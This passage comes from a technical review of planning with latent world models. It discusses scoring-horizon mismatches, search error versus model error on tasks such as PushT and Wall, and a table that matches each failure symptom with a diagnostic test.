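Suppose the goal is 2 steps away, H = 6 and K = 3. One plan walks to the goal at once and stays there. Another waits for 4 steps and then walks. Both are at the goal at step 6, so a score based only on the final state rates them equally. If the planner picks the second plan, the robot stands still for 3 steps, replans from the same place and may pick it again. Even with a perfect world model, the robot may never arrive. A penalty for every step before arrival would break the tie.

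Vesessook and Yang studied this mismatch in LeWorldModel-type models in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026 workshop). Scoring at step H made usable models look bad. Scoring at step K restored performance on PushT and TwoRoom, and summing costs along the plan largely restored it on a broader set of standard tasks.

A planner that scores plans at step K ignores everything after K. The robot at the door would still walk to the wall if it scored plans by straight-line distance at step 3. On a deceptive navigation task with a distant door, the planner succeeded at most 26.5 percent of the time with any score Vesessook and Yang tried, including versions with a learned value. Giving the planner waypoints and a controller to travel between them raised the success rate to between 78.8 and 92.7 percent.

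The waypoints show that the model's latent states were good enough to solve the task. The result covers only the scores in the comparison, so another critic could still have solved it. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also worked well, so some of the gain may come from the recordings rather than from planning. Vesessook and Yang recommend that benchmarks report how often the planner replans, at which step it scores plans, and how it turns a plan into control.

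How an evaluation sets its goals can matter as much. In the LeWorldModel reproduction, Singh changed only how the test built each goal, and the same model's success rate fell from 84 to 8 percent.

### Separating the model's failures from the planner's

A published success rate usually comes from one model with one search method. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, worked out how much of the failure belongs to the search. They define model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same model, score and computation. The remaining failures are search error. Nobody can try every planner, but any better one gives a bound:

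search error ≥ failure rate of the usual planner − failure rate of the better planner.

Yin and colleagues found a better planner by looking at how the models process actions. DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and a third model, DDP-WM, predict five actions at a time. In the PushT training data, neighbouring actions are similar, and 79 percent of the variation in actions is between blocks of five rather than within them. The usual CEM samples every action independently, so the five actions in a block largely cancel out, and only 20 percent of the variation is between blocks. The better planner samples one action per block and repeats it five times, with the same number of simulated plans.

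Changing the search reduced failures from 135 to 61 over 1,188 episodes on PushT, Wall and PointMaze. At least 55 percent of the original failures therefore came from the search, or at least 38 percent after allowing for chance. The lower bound was 74 percent on the two navigation tasks and 34 percent on PushT. On Wall, switching from DINO-WM's predictor to DDP-WM's avoided 2 of 13 failures, while keeping DINO-WM and changing the search avoided 11. Researchers who rank models by success rate can easily miss an effect of that size.

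Their "model error" includes errors in the score, so the bound doesn't show whether the world model or the distance caused the other failures. "Search error" also includes choosing plans whose predicted cost is too low. With a different search method that executes the single best-scoring plan instead of an average, repeating actions lowered success on PushT from 52 to 34 of 96 episodes. In a sample of 24 tasks, the chosen plans had a median predicted cost of 0.132, but the states they reached had a median cost of 0.535. More than a third of the plans' five-step movements were outside the range of the training data.

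Replanning hid part of the difference between the searches. On the navigation tasks with DINO-WM and DDP-WM, the usual search had failed in 179 of 600 episodes after one round of planning, and the new one in 110. After three rounds, the failures fell to 33 and 6. A tester who sees only the final success rate misses most of the search's mistakes, which matter when a robot can't be allowed two failed attempts.

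### From symptom to test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The score is far above the return, and the critic gives different values to the imagined and real end states | The world model predicts the wrong end state | Replace the model with the simulator |
| The score is far above the return, but the critic gives both end states the same value | The critic is wrong about the real state | Continue from that state with the planner, then with the actor |
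| All scores are too high by about the same amount | A shared error, which may be harmless | Rank correlation among plans from one saved state |
| A known solution scores higher than every candidate | The search missed it | Start the search near known solutions, or add candidates |
| A known solution scores lower than the chosen plan | The model or the critic | Score the real outcomes of both plans |
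| More candidates raise the score but not the return | The search exploits errors in the score | Compare predicted and real outcomes at each search size |
| A longer horizon helps with the simulator but not with the model | Compounding error | Measure the model's error at each step of the chosen plans |
| The agent fails at detours even with the simulator | The distance or critic ignores the obstacle, or the search is too small | Score a known detour, then use real returns in place of the critic |
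| The agent keeps putting off its last move | The planner scores a step that the agent never reaches | Score at step K, or at every step, with the same networks |
| Success is high with replanning and low without it | New observations make up for poor plans | Execute all the final candidates of one search |
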